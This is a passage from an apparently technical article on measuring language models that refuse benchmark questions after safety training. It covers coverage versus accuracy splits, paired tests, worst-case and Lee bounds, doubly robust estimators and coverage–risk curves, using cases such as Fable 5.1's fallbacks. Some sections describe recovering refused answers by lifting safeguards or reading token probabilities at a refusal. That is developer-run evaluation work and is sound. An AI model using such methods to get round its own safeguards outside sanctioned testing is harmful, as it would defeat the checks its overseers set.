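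The same effect explains why the totals overstated the loss from reduced coverage. That calculation counted each of the 180 missing answers as 0.81 of a correct answer, as if the model had stopped answering questions of average difficulty. The changes in which questions it answered actually removed 120 correct answers and added 8, a net loss of 11.2 percentage points rather than 14.6. The 3.4-point difference also distorts the other part of the calculation, turning a 1.6-point loss on the matched questions into an apparent gain of 1.8.

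Safety training could plausibly concentrate refusals on hard questions in two ways. Advanced chemistry or biology questions are more likely than simple ones to touch on restricted material, so a model trained to refuse such material will tend to refuse hard questions. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty will also decline the questions it finds hardest. If the refused questions are easy instead, the effect on accuracy among the answered questions is reversed.

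Outsiders often have only the totals. If the developer publishes results by subject, they can reduce the problem by doing the calculation separately for each subject, since questions within one subject are likely to differ less in difficulty. The question-by-question split also needs accurate labels for individual responses. If a judge mistakes the later model's answer for a refusal, it counts a question both models answered as one that only the earlier model answered. Hand-labelling a sample can correct the total number of answers, but it doesn't identify the misplaced questions outside the sample.

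### Testing whether the matched answers really got worse

A drop of 16 correct answers across the 790 matched questions might be due to chance. To find out, the evaluator needs to count the questions whose results changed. Both models answered the same 618 questions correctly and the same 96 incorrectly, so these 714 don't contribute to the difference. Of the other 76, 46 went from right to wrong and 30 went from wrong to right.

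If safety training had not affected the model's ability on these questions, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test checks this by comparing the observed split of 46 to 30 with 76 tosses of a fair coin. The tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

A confidence interval is more useful, because it also shows how large the loss might be. With n matched questions, b changes from right to wrong and c changes from wrong to right, the change in accuracy is (c − b)/n and its standard error is:

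√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the change is −16/790, or −2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about −4.2 to +0.1. A small loss of ability is the most likely explanation, but the data are also just compatible with no loss. They rule out a large loss on these questions, such as ten points.

If an evaluator treated the two scores on the matched questions as unrelated samples instead of pairing the results, the interval would widen to about −5.7 to +1.7. The wider interval allows for the chance that one model got easier questions, which is impossible here because both models answered the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for this reason, and they require no extra questions or runs.

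The 12.0-point drop from unanswered questions is more certain. Its margin of error is about 2 points, so the random choice of questions could not explain it.

If the earlier and later models differ only in a safeguard filter, their matched answers should differ only by chance, so the paired test can be used to check the experiment itself. A clear fall would suggest some other difference between the runs, or a hidden limit like the one Anthropic briefly imposed on Fable 5. An evaluator who has trained a control can run the same test on the control's answers.

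### Sample size, repeated attempts and related questions

A loss of two points is hard to detect with 790 questions. If about the same share of answers changed in each direction, an evaluator would need roughly 1,800 matched questions for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. Small subgroups give much less precise estimates. With 100 matched chemistry questions, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so a reported three-point fall in chemistry and two-point rise in physics would mean very little.

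Refusals make this harder because each question the later model declines leaves one fewer to compare, so a benchmark that was large enough before safety training may be too small afterward.

Running each model several times can reduce the uncertainty in the comparison. Some of the 76 changed results might have changed even if the evaluator had run the earlier model twice. Suppose such a rerun changes 60 of the 790 results, and the later model is about equally variable. Then most of the uncertainty comes from randomness between attempts. If the evaluator runs both models five times and averages each question's results, the margin of error falls from 2.2 points to about 1.3. An average change of −2.0 points would then have an interval from −3.3 to −0.7, which excludes zero.

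Under the same assumptions, even a thousand attempts per question would leave a margin of about one point, because the test would still use the same 790 questions. Five attempts at each question are not equivalent to 3,950 separate questions, so the evaluator should average the attempts at each question and treat the result as a single data point. Miller advises against lowering the randomness setting to get more stable results, since that can change the model's performance as well as the noise.

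A question can also fall into more than one group when each model attempts it several times. For example, a model might answer it three times out of five and refuse it twice. A simple solution is to pair the earlier model's first attempt with the later model's first attempt, and so on for the other attempts, then split the drop for each pair of runs and average the five splits.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If five questions concern the same passage and the model misreads it, it may get all five wrong. If the results within each group of m questions have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance is larger by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 between the changes in their results, that factor is 2.2. The margin of error in the example would grow from 2.2 to 3.2 points, and the interval would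 run from about −5.2 to +1.2.

A clustered standard error corrects this by measuring how much results vary between groups of related questions instead of treating every question as independent. Miller found that on some popular benchmarks the clustered standard error was more than three times as large as the ordinary one.

### Fable 5.1 with and without help

Published results rarely include the answers to individual questions, but two scores and a count can be enough for a partial split. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, provides all three for two benchmarks. Because Fable 5.1 often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, Vals AI set Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It calculated one score that credited the tasks on which a fallback had helped and another that counted all of them as failures.

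On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 had help from a fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks and handled the other 67 alone. It solved 28 of those 67, which gives a score of 10.69% if successes with a fallback don't count. Counting them adds 32 tasks, for a total of 60 and a score of 22.90%. The same calculation works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where fallbacks were much rarer.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
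| Score with fallback tasks credited | 22.90% | 85.02% |
| Score with fallback tasks as failures | 10.69% | 79.03% |
| Share of tasks Fable 5.1 handled alone | 67 of 262 (25.6%) | 244 of 267 (91.4%) |
| Solved alone | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Solved with a fallback | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |

Fable 5.1's low score of 10.69% on SRE Bench is mostly a result of low coverage. It solved 41.8% of the tasks it handled alone. Without its safeguards, it might have solved more or less than 41.8% of the whole benchmark, because the tasks that triggered them may have been easier or harder than the rest.

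The gap between the two scores reflects only the tasks that a fallback model completed successfully, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards stopped Fable 5.1. On SRE Bench the gap is 12.2 points. If the fallback models had failed every task, both scores would have been 10.69% and the gap would have been zero, even though the safeguards had stopped Fable 5.1 on three-quarters of the benchmark. Measuring the effect of the safeguards therefore also requires the number of fallback tasks. Vals AI also gives both scores for two legal benchmarks, which fell by about a point each, but it doesn't give the counts needed to tell how often the safeguards interrupted legal work.

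The gap between 41.8% and 16.4% also doesn't show how much better Fable 5.1 is than the Opus models. The models worked on different tasks, and Fable 5.1 may have done part of the work before a fallback took over. Running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks would help. If it did equally well on the group of 67 tasks and the group of 195, the two groups would probably be similar in difficulty.

The reported margin of error is also probably too small. Vals AI puts ±2.60 points beside the 22.90%, which is the standard error for 262 unrelated tasks, but these tasks are probably related. Their number matches the 262 compiled programs in *SRE-Bench*, a reverse-engineering test from Columbia University's DAPLab in which an agent has to work out what software does without its source code. The lab's experts wrote 19 programs and produced all 262 versions from them by adding different protections against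 analysis. An agent that understands one program may well succeed on several of its versions. In the extreme case, where an agent solved either every version of a program or none, the standard error would be nearly 10 points.

For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the total of 267 is three times the 89 tasks in version 2.0, so Vals AI probably counted three attempts at each task. The 23 fallback cases could then come from as few as eight tasks. Even if all 23 were independent, a success rate of 16 out of 23 would have a 95% interval from about 49% to 84%, too wide to establish that performance was worse when a fallback was used.

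When an evaluator has two scores but no count of unanswered questions, they can still set a limit on how many questions the model answered. On the graduate-level science test reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the original Fable 5's two scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. The difference, 37.62% of the questions, must consist of questions that the second model got right, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.38% itself. It got 55.56% of all questions right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.56/62.38, or 89%, and the drop to 55.56% came overwhelmingly from unanswered questions.

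### Agents' Last Exam

A better comparison between models uses only the tasks that each one completed without help. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with Fable 5. The benchmark consists of long professional tasks, such as reviewing chest X-rays and deciding which of two readers marked an abnormality correctly. The paper reports that Fable 5 fully completed 22.0% of the public tasks, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8.

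Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 sometimes took over mid-task. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Huang (2026), one of the benchmark's core contributors, announced that the team had confirmed the "downgrade" of Fable 5.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those same tasks. On this fairer comparison, the gap between the two models shrank from 2.0 points to 1.0. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.

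These figures don't quite add up. According to the article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the overall pass rate 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%, not 22.0%. The two rates would fit 23 passes out of 101 tasks and 9 out of 51, which together account for the benchmark's 152 public tasks but give an overall pass rate of only 21.1%. The discrepancy may arise because the 22.0% averages several runs and the split comes from just one. Sun and colleagues repeated some of their tests, and Fable 5's pass rate on the middle difficulty tier corresponds to 11.5 of 55 tasks, which a single run could not produce.

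If the 101-task reconstruction is right, GPT-5.5 passed 24 of those tasks and Fable 5 passed 23. A one-task lead is no evidence that either model is better. The models also ran in different agent software, with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's overall pass rate varied from 19.1% to 24.0% when only the software changed.

The SRE Bench counts don't show whether the diverted tasks were unusually hard, but GPT-5.5's results help answer this. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so the diverted tasks seem to have been about as difficult for it as the others. The selection effect is therefore a less likely reason for the lower pass rate after Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8's weaker performance is a more plausible explanation, although with about 50 diverted tasks the difference could also be chance.

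### What the matched questions leave out

A comparison on matched questions covers only the questions that both models answered. In LatchBio's test, Fable 5.1 answered just 7 of 100 tasks, so it could be compared with any other model on at most 7. Even a large matched set can miss the subjects that matter most, because the later model is most likely to refuse on the restricted topics where safety training concentrates.

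In the 1,000-question example, training may have left the later model's chemistry knowledge intact, so that it would get the same 120 right as before if it answered the 190 questions it newly withheld. Or training may have damaged that knowledge so badly that it would get only 40 right. Both possibilities fit every count in the example, including the two-point fall on the matched questions. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to estimate forced-answer accuracy, which is the model's accuracy when it has to answer every question.

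## Estimating what the model would have scored on the questions it refused

When someone skips a survey question, statisticians can assume the person had an opinion and treat that unknown opinion as missing data. An evaluator can treat a refusal the same way, by assuming the model would have answered, rightly or wrongly, if it had been required to respond.

### Worst-case bounds

The safest method assumes nothing about whether the model would have answered the refused questions correctly. Suppose a model answers C of N questions correctly and leaves U unanswered. If it were made to answer every question, its accuracy would be between C/N, if all the new answers were wrong, and (C + U)/N, if they were all right. These limits hold provided that making the model answer everything wouldn't change the answers it already gives.

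In the 1,000-question example, the earlier model got 784 right and left 20 unanswered, so its forced-answer accuracy is between 78.4% and 80.4%. The later model got 656 right and left 200 unanswered, which gives a range of 65.6% to 85.6%. Pairing the earlier model's upper limit with the later model's lower limit gives the largest possible loss, and the opposite pairing gives the largest possible gain:

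65.6 − 80.4 = −14.8 points

85.6 − 78.4 = +7.2 points

Without further assumptions, the evaluator can't tell whether the model got better or worse. A bigger benchmark wouldn't help much, because the gap between a model's lowest and highest possible scores is the share of questions it leaves unanswered. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) says more generally that bounds are valid under minimal assumptions but can be wide when much of the data is missing. On SRE Bench, an extreme case, Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 262 tasks alone and had help from a fallback on 195, so without its safeguards it might have solved anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%.

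### Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond

Bounds can also help when nobody has published the number of refusals. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 handled the requests Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% without it on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 multiple-choice questions.

If both scores come from the same runs, Fable 5 refused at least the 37.6% of questions that separate them. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. These limits also determine its accuracy on the questions it answered:

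| Share refused | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 37.6% | 62.4% | 55.56/62.38 = 89.1% |
| 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.56/55.56 = 100% |

The uncertainty comes from the 6.8% of questions that were still answered incorrectly with the fallback. The top row shows the result if Fable 5 made all of those mistakes, and the bottom row shows the result if Opus 4.8 did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* implies, but doesn't state, that the two scores come from the same runs. If they come from different runs, chance differences in answers and refusals could shift both limits.

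A more specific estimate uses Opus 4.8's own score, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page lists as 92.42% on the whole test. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions Fable 5 refused, then Fable 5 refused 37.62%/0.9242, or 40.7%, of the questions and got about 93.7% of the rest right. This estimate would be wrong if the refused questions were unusually hard or easy for Opus 4.8.

The share of questions refused also does not show how much of the test covers restricted subjects. Vals AI asks each question with two prompts, one of which begins with five worked examples, including two on genetics. Those examples, rather than the question itself, could have triggered a biology filter.

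### Why the answered questions are a poor guide

A model's accuracy on the questions it answered is a safe estimate of its accuracy on the rest only if the unanswered questions are like a random sample of the whole test. Statisticians call this condition "missing completely at random". In the 1,000-question example, using this estimate would put forced-answer accuracy at 80% before safety training and 82% after, an apparent improvement.

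*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts safety refusals in this category, alongside slow connections and exceeded usage limits. Unlike a dropped connection, a refusal usually depends on the content of the question.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show how uneven refusals can be. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 produced all 154 confirmed refusals. In one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, and in another, 58 and 33. Researchers who discarded the refusals would lose far more of the responses about North Koreans. Scoring refusals as ordinary text caused a different error. It lowered the ratio of North Korean to American scores on one word-list measure of bias from 2.16 to 1.95, which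 made North Koreans appear to face less bias even though Llama refused prompts about them more often.

Filling in the missing answers can still be a useful check. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with two options per question, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats it with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. A conclusion that holds in both analyses is less likely to depend on the refusals, though only the worst-case bounds cover every possible set of missing answers.

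### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Evaluators can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can see how much difference each one makes. Safety training isn't meant to teach a model chemistry or biology, so in the 1,000-question example it is reasonable to assume that the later model, if forced to answer the 200 questions it refused, would do no better on them overall than the earlier model.

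The later model lost 16 correct answers on the matched questions and gained at most 8 on the questions that only it answered. If it could at best match the earlier model on the rest, its best possible result is a loss of 0.8 points, which rules out an improvement. The range of possible changes in score narrows from −14.8 to +7.2 points to −14.8 to −0.8 points.

If every question has four options, the evaluator might also assume that the later model would do at least as well as random guessing on the 200 questions it refused. It would then get at least 50 right, which raises the lower limit on its score to 70.6% and reduces the largest possible loss to 9.8 points. This assumption is less secure, because test writers often choose wrong options that appeal to people with partial knowledge, and a model could choose them more often than chance.

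A stronger assumption produces a single estimate. The earlier model got 664 of the matched questions right, and the later model got 618 of those right too, or 93%. Of the 126 that the earlier model got wrong, the later model got 30 right, or 24%. The evaluator could apply these rates to the 190 questions that only the earlier model answered, of which it got 120 right and 70 wrong:

120 × 0.93 + 70 × 0.24 ≈ 128

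Adding these to the 656 correct answers gives 784, or 78.4%. The ten questions that neither model answered could raise this to 79.4%.

This estimate is probably too high. It implies that the later model would get 128 of the 190 questions right, compared with 120 for the earlier model, even though the later model did worse on the matched questions. The calculation treats all the questions the earlier model got wrong as equally hard. The ones the later model refused were probably harder than the others, so the later model would be less likely to get them right. Grouping the questions by subject and difficulty should reduce this error.

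### The counterfactual score

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) develops a more general version of this approach. It covers abstaining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories but may decline when unsure. In one example, a hospital is choosing between radiology programs. A radiologist examines the scans that a program declines, but the hospital may sometimes have to rely on the prediction the program withheld, so it needs to know how good those predictions are.

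The target is the counterfactual score, which is the average score a classifier would get if it could not abstain. If right answers earn one point and wrong answers earn none, this is forced-answer accuracy. Evaluators can estimate it from the answers the classifier did give if two conditions hold.

**Missing at random** means that among questions with the same characteristics, whether the model answers is unrelated to whether its answer would be right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier answers or abstains without access to the correct answer.

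This condition is harder to meet with language models. The proof accounts for every detail of a question, but an evaluator may have only a few labels, such as subject and difficulty. Public test questions may also have leaked into the training data. A model that reasons before it responds may abstain because its reasoning went badly on that attempt, in which case the answers it gives to a question would be better than those it withholds.

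**Positivity**, also called overlap, means that the model has some chance of answering every question. Without it, there may be no observed answers to use in estimating the missing ones.

If both conditions hold, the evaluator builds two statistical models from the test results. One predicts the score m that the tested model would get on a question, and the other predicts the probability p that it would answer. Each question then contributes:

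m + (a/p) × (s − m)

Here a is 1 if the model answered the question and 0 if it didn't, and s is the actual score. The estimate is the average of this expression over all questions. For an unanswered question, the expression equals the prediction m. For an answered question, the second term corrects the prediction, and this correction gets more weight when the model rarely answers questions of that kind.

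In an example from the paper, a classifier faces 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It answers all the easy cases correctly. It answers 10 of the hard cases, chosen at random, and gets 8 right. Its conditional accuracy is 58/60, or 97%, but it would get 80% of all the hard cases right, so its counterfactual score is 90%.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts 60% accuracy on the hard cases. The predictions alone give 50 + 30 = 80 correct answers out of 100. But the classifier answered 10 of the hard cases, a fifth of them, and got 8 right when the evaluator predicted 6. The two extra correct answers count five times each, which adds 10 and raises the total to 90.

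If the evaluator correctly predicts 80% but has the wrong probability of answering, the total is again 90. The classifier got exactly as many visible hard cases right as predicted, so the correction is zero whatever the weight. Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because it works if either of the two predictions is right.

Choe and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each. With flexible statistical models, its 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers about 5% of the time, as they should. Intervals that used only the predicted scores missed it 64% to 91% of the time. With simple linear models, which suited neither the scores nor the abstentions, the doubly robust intervals missed it every time.

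Margins of error should also be wider here when questions are related. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) adapt the estimator to missing human ratings of chatbots, where one user may rate several responses. They also describe how to check the missing-at-random assumption by calculating how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to affect both missingness and scores to overturn a result. With refusals, that factor might be how dangerous a question looks.

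### When a model refuses a whole topic

A firm content rule breaks the positivity condition. Suppose a benchmark contains 50 virology questions and the model refuses all of them on every attempt. The evaluator has no virology answers to learn from, and the estimator's weight would be one divided by zero. Statistical software may still produce a number by extrapolating from botany or genetics. But if two models refuse every virology question and behave identically on the rest, one could be able to answer 45 of the 50 correctly and the other only 5, and running the test more times wouldn't distinguish them.

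Safeguards can come close to this, as they did with Fable 5.1 on LatchBio's pathogen tasks.

The estimator can still appear to work. In one image-recognition experiment by Choe and colleagues, two classifiers shared an underlying predictor but used fixed confidence thresholds to decide when to abstain. The estimator correctly found no difference between their counterfactual scores. The researchers attributed this to luck, because the classifiers abstained on similar images and happened to score similarly on them.

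They suggest that auditors could require a vendor's classifier to have some minimum chance of answering every input. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would then have to answer some of them at random. A developer might allow that in a closed test, but probably not in a public product. Without those answers, the evaluator can leave the topic out and limit the conclusion to the remaining questions, or report worst-case bounds for the topic separately.

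### Lee bounds

Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients die before a trial can measure how well they recovered. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (2024) describes one solution, *principal stratification*. It groups patients by whether they would survive under each treatment, so researchers can define the treatment's effect on those who would survive either way. Researchers can't identify these patients directly, because each receives only one treatment.

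An evaluator who gives both models every question doesn't have this difficulty, because they can see which questions are matched. These correspond to the patients who would survive either way. But if the models answered different samples of questions, or the developer published only totals, the evaluator can use Lee bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the method assumes the treatment changes responses in only one direction. Here, that means the later model never answers a question the earlier model would have refused.

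In the 1,000-question example, the later model answered 800 questions, and the earlier model answered those and 180 more. If the earlier model got all 180 wrong, it got 784 of the other 800 right, or 98%. If it got all 180 right, it got 604 of the other 800 right, or 75.5%. The later model scored 82% on those 800, so the totals put the change on the questions both models answered between −16.0 and +6.5 points.

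The actual change was −2.0 points, well inside that range, although the assumption isn't quite true because the later model answered ten questions that the earlier one didn't. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the bounds are more complex without this assumption. Lee bounds also apply only to questions that both models would answer, so they can't measure the later model's knowledge of the topics it refuses.

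### Running the model without its safeguards

If a filter causes the refusals, the developer can switch it off and run the test again. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted, averaged 94.1% on GPQA Diamond over five trials. That is close to the estimate of 93.7% for the questions Fable 5 answered itself, so the underlying model probably isn't weak in the refused subjects. Anthropic and Vals AI ran the test separately, so the small difference between the figures means little.

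Sometimes a run like this is the only way to get a score. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block this task, so Anthropic published results only for Mythos 5, which passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests. The worst-case bounds for Fable 5 would have been 0% and 100%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without safeguards describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use. Customers therefore have good reason to want the score with safeguards as well, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do needs the score without them. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for that score, as they did with Mythos 5.

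Evaluators can't switch off a filter to remove refusals that come from the model's own training. If the model refuses only because it is unsure, they can ask both the earlier and later models for their best guess. Answers obtained by bypassing a refusal can understate a model's ability, so a low score on them doesn't establish that the model has lost knowledge.

### Reading the option probabilities at a refusal

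Even when a model begins its reply with "I cannot", it assigns some probability to beginning with each possible answer instead. Evaluators can sometimes read these probabilities, but not if a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model.

Zahraei and colleagues estimated the answers that models refused to give to their survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa. When one of their 26 models refused, they took its probabilities for the first token of the reply, kept only those for valid answers and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then used these probabilities to calculate the average answer.

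For example, suppose a question has a scale from 1 to 4, and a model gives those four answers probabilities of 1%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The other 95% goes to words that would begin a refusal. Rescaling gives 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%, with an average of 2.4. If people in the survey averaged 2.1, the model is off by 0.3 on a scale that spans 3 points. Its accuracy, which the study defines as closeness to the survey average, is therefore 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

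On the 29 most sensitive questions, the withheld answers averaged 0.718, and the answers the models gave freely averaged 0.690. The withheld answers were closer to the surveys in 19 of the 23 models with training beyond pretraining. When the researchers excluded responses that probably weren't real refusals, the withheld answers' advantage grew slightly. They concluded that safety training had blocked the models from expressing knowledge they still had.

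OLMo-32B's training history fits this explanation, because its refusals nearly quadrupled during fine-tuning while the answers it still gave ended up no worse. These results come from only one English phrasing of the questions. The measured increase in refusals also depends on the starting point, because the version with only pretraining already failed to answer 20.5% of the time, and refusals fell to 9.3% before rising.

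To check whether a smaller model, OLMo-7B, had merely stopped answering the harder questions, Zahraei and colleagues measured its accuracy on only the questions it answered at all four stages of training. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 after pretraining to 0.581 at the third stage. This is stronger evidence that further training had not damaged the model's answers, though it can't show how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

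The comparison between withheld and given answers is less reliable. The method works only in aggregate, because changing the labels or their order can change the result for a single question. When the researchers expanded the set from 29 sensitive questions to 222, the difference in average accuracy disappeared, although the withheld answers still matched the full distribution of survey responses better. They take this to mean that the effect is limited to topics that safety training targets, but it could also mean that the original result depended on the particular 29 questions.

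Averaging the probabilities may also inflate the score of a model that knows nothing. If it gives all four options equal probability, its average is 2.5, which scores a perfect 1 whenever the survey average is also 2.5. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a general measurement error would affect less sensitive questions too, and they found no similar advantage on the moderately sensitive ones. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the survey averages or the models' uncertainty could differ between the two sets of questions.

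On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the evaluator can take the most probable option as the model's answer instead of averaging. This method is worth checking on questions the model did answer. Zahraei and colleagues found that the most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. The match may be worse on difficult science questions, which often require a model to reason at length before answering. The evaluator should therefore use the same method for the earlier and later models, rather than compare one model's immediate guesses with the other's reasoned answers.

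### Forced answers in the 1,000-question example

Suppose the developer gets both models to answer every question. The earlier model answers 12 of its 20 withheld questions correctly, and the later model answers 118 of its 200 correctly.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 784 | 656 | −128 |
| Correct answers withheld | 12 | 118 | +106 |
| Correct when forced to answer | 796 | 774 | −22 |

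Forced-answer accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.4%, a capability loss of 2.2 points. The other 10.6 points of the 12.8-point drop came from the later model refusing more questions that it would have got right. The question-by-question split gave a higher figure of 12.0 points for newly unanswered questions because it counted every one that the earlier model had answered correctly, including some that the later model would have got wrong.

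Of the 22 correct answers lost, 16 were on the 790 matched questions (2.0%) and 6 were on the other 210 (2.9%), so safety training doesn't seem to have badly damaged the model's knowledge of the topics it now refuses. The estimate of 78.4% to 79.4% from the matched questions was one to two points too high.

The forced answers also make the paired comparison more precise by extending it to all 1,000 questions. If 61 results changed from right to wrong and 39 from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −4.2 to −0.2 points. The data from the matched questions alone were compatible with no loss.

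## Drawing and reading coverage–risk curves

After forcing a model to answer every question, an evaluator can check which answers it normally withholds. If a model declines 200 questions because it is unsure, most of the withheld answers should be wrong. In the 1,000-question example, 118 of the later model's 200 withheld answers would have been right, so most of its abstentions removed a correct answer. Researchers in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, compare such systems using a curve that shows how the error rate changes as a system answers fewer questions.

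### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs E, an abstention costs A and a right answer costs nothing. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p)E. Abstaining costs A for certain. Answering is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)E < A, or:

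p > 1 − A/E

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for an abstention, the system should answer only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. Standard benchmarks penalize the two equally, since they give no points for either. On a four-option test, the best guess is right at least a quarter of the time, so a system with accurate probabilities gains nothing by abstaining once the penalty for abstaining reaches three-quarters of the penalty for an error.

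Costs can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An engineer could instead cap the error rate and have the system answer as many questions as possible, or fix the coverage and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same strategy. The system ranks questions by their chance of error, answers those below a threshold and declines those above it. If needed, it chooses at random whether to answer questions exactly on the threshold.

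At a fixed coverage, a system minimizes its expected number of errors by answering the questions it is least likely to get wrong. If it answers a question with a 40% chance of error and declines one with a 10% chance, swapping them lowers the expected number of errors and leaves coverage unchanged. Once the system answers the safest questions first, no such swap can help. An evaluator can therefore compare two models at the same coverage without deciding how bad an error is.

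*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class of input.

### Predictors and selectors

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a system as a predictor, which produces an answer to every question, and a selector, which decides whether to give that answer. Coverage is the share of questions on which the selector gives the answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers given, or one minus conditional accuracy. The later model in the example therefore has a selective risk of 18% at 80% coverage. Neither number is informative alone, because a selector can avoid all errors by withholding every answer, so El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between the two.

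Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. They gave each answer a confidence score and withheld the answers below a threshold. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because only their order affects which answers the system withholds first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it classified all of them. The error rate fell to 2.6% when it classified only the 90% of images with the highest confidence scores, and to 0.9% when it classified only the top 79%.

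Their selector was a separate threshold, so adjusting it did not affect the network's answers, whereas safety training can change a model's answers and refusals at the same time.

### Drawing a curve

An evaluator can draw a coverage–risk curve in four steps:

1. Get an answer to every question and mark it right or wrong.
2. Record a confidence score for each answer.
3. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
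4. For each number k from 1 to N, calculate the error rate among the k most confident answers and plot it against k/N.

Here are the results for ten questions, already sorted.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the model stops here | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
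| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.65 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.45 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.30 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Coverage goes on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis, so a lower curve is better. At the right end of the curve, the model answers everything and gets 30% wrong. Withholding the least confident answer removes an error, and the risk falls to 22%. Withholding the next one removes a correct answer, and the risk rises to 25%.

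The left side of any curve is unreliable because each point there depends on few answers. With 1,000 questions, the point at 5% coverage is based on 50. To estimate the margin of error, the evaluator can resample the questions with replacement many times and redraw the curve each time. If several answers have the same confidence, the evaluator should order them at random, since leaving them in file order could put an easy subject first.

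Some tests accept an expression of uncertainty as a valid answer, such as PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that can be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) treat "maybe" as an answer that can be right or wrong, and count abstentions separately. They found that accuracy varied only modestly between six language models, while withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error rate.

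### Choosing a confidence score

There are four common ways to score a language model's confidence:

- **Answer probability** is the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer. The evaluator can add up the logarithms of the token probabilities or average them, so that long answers don't automatically score lower.
- **Stated confidence** is a percentage or rating that the model gives when asked how sure it is. It can depend heavily on the wording of the request.
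- **Agreement between samples** measures how often the model gives the same answer when it attempts a question several times. A version called semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, then measures how widely the attempts are spread across the groups.
- **Self-verification** shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True".

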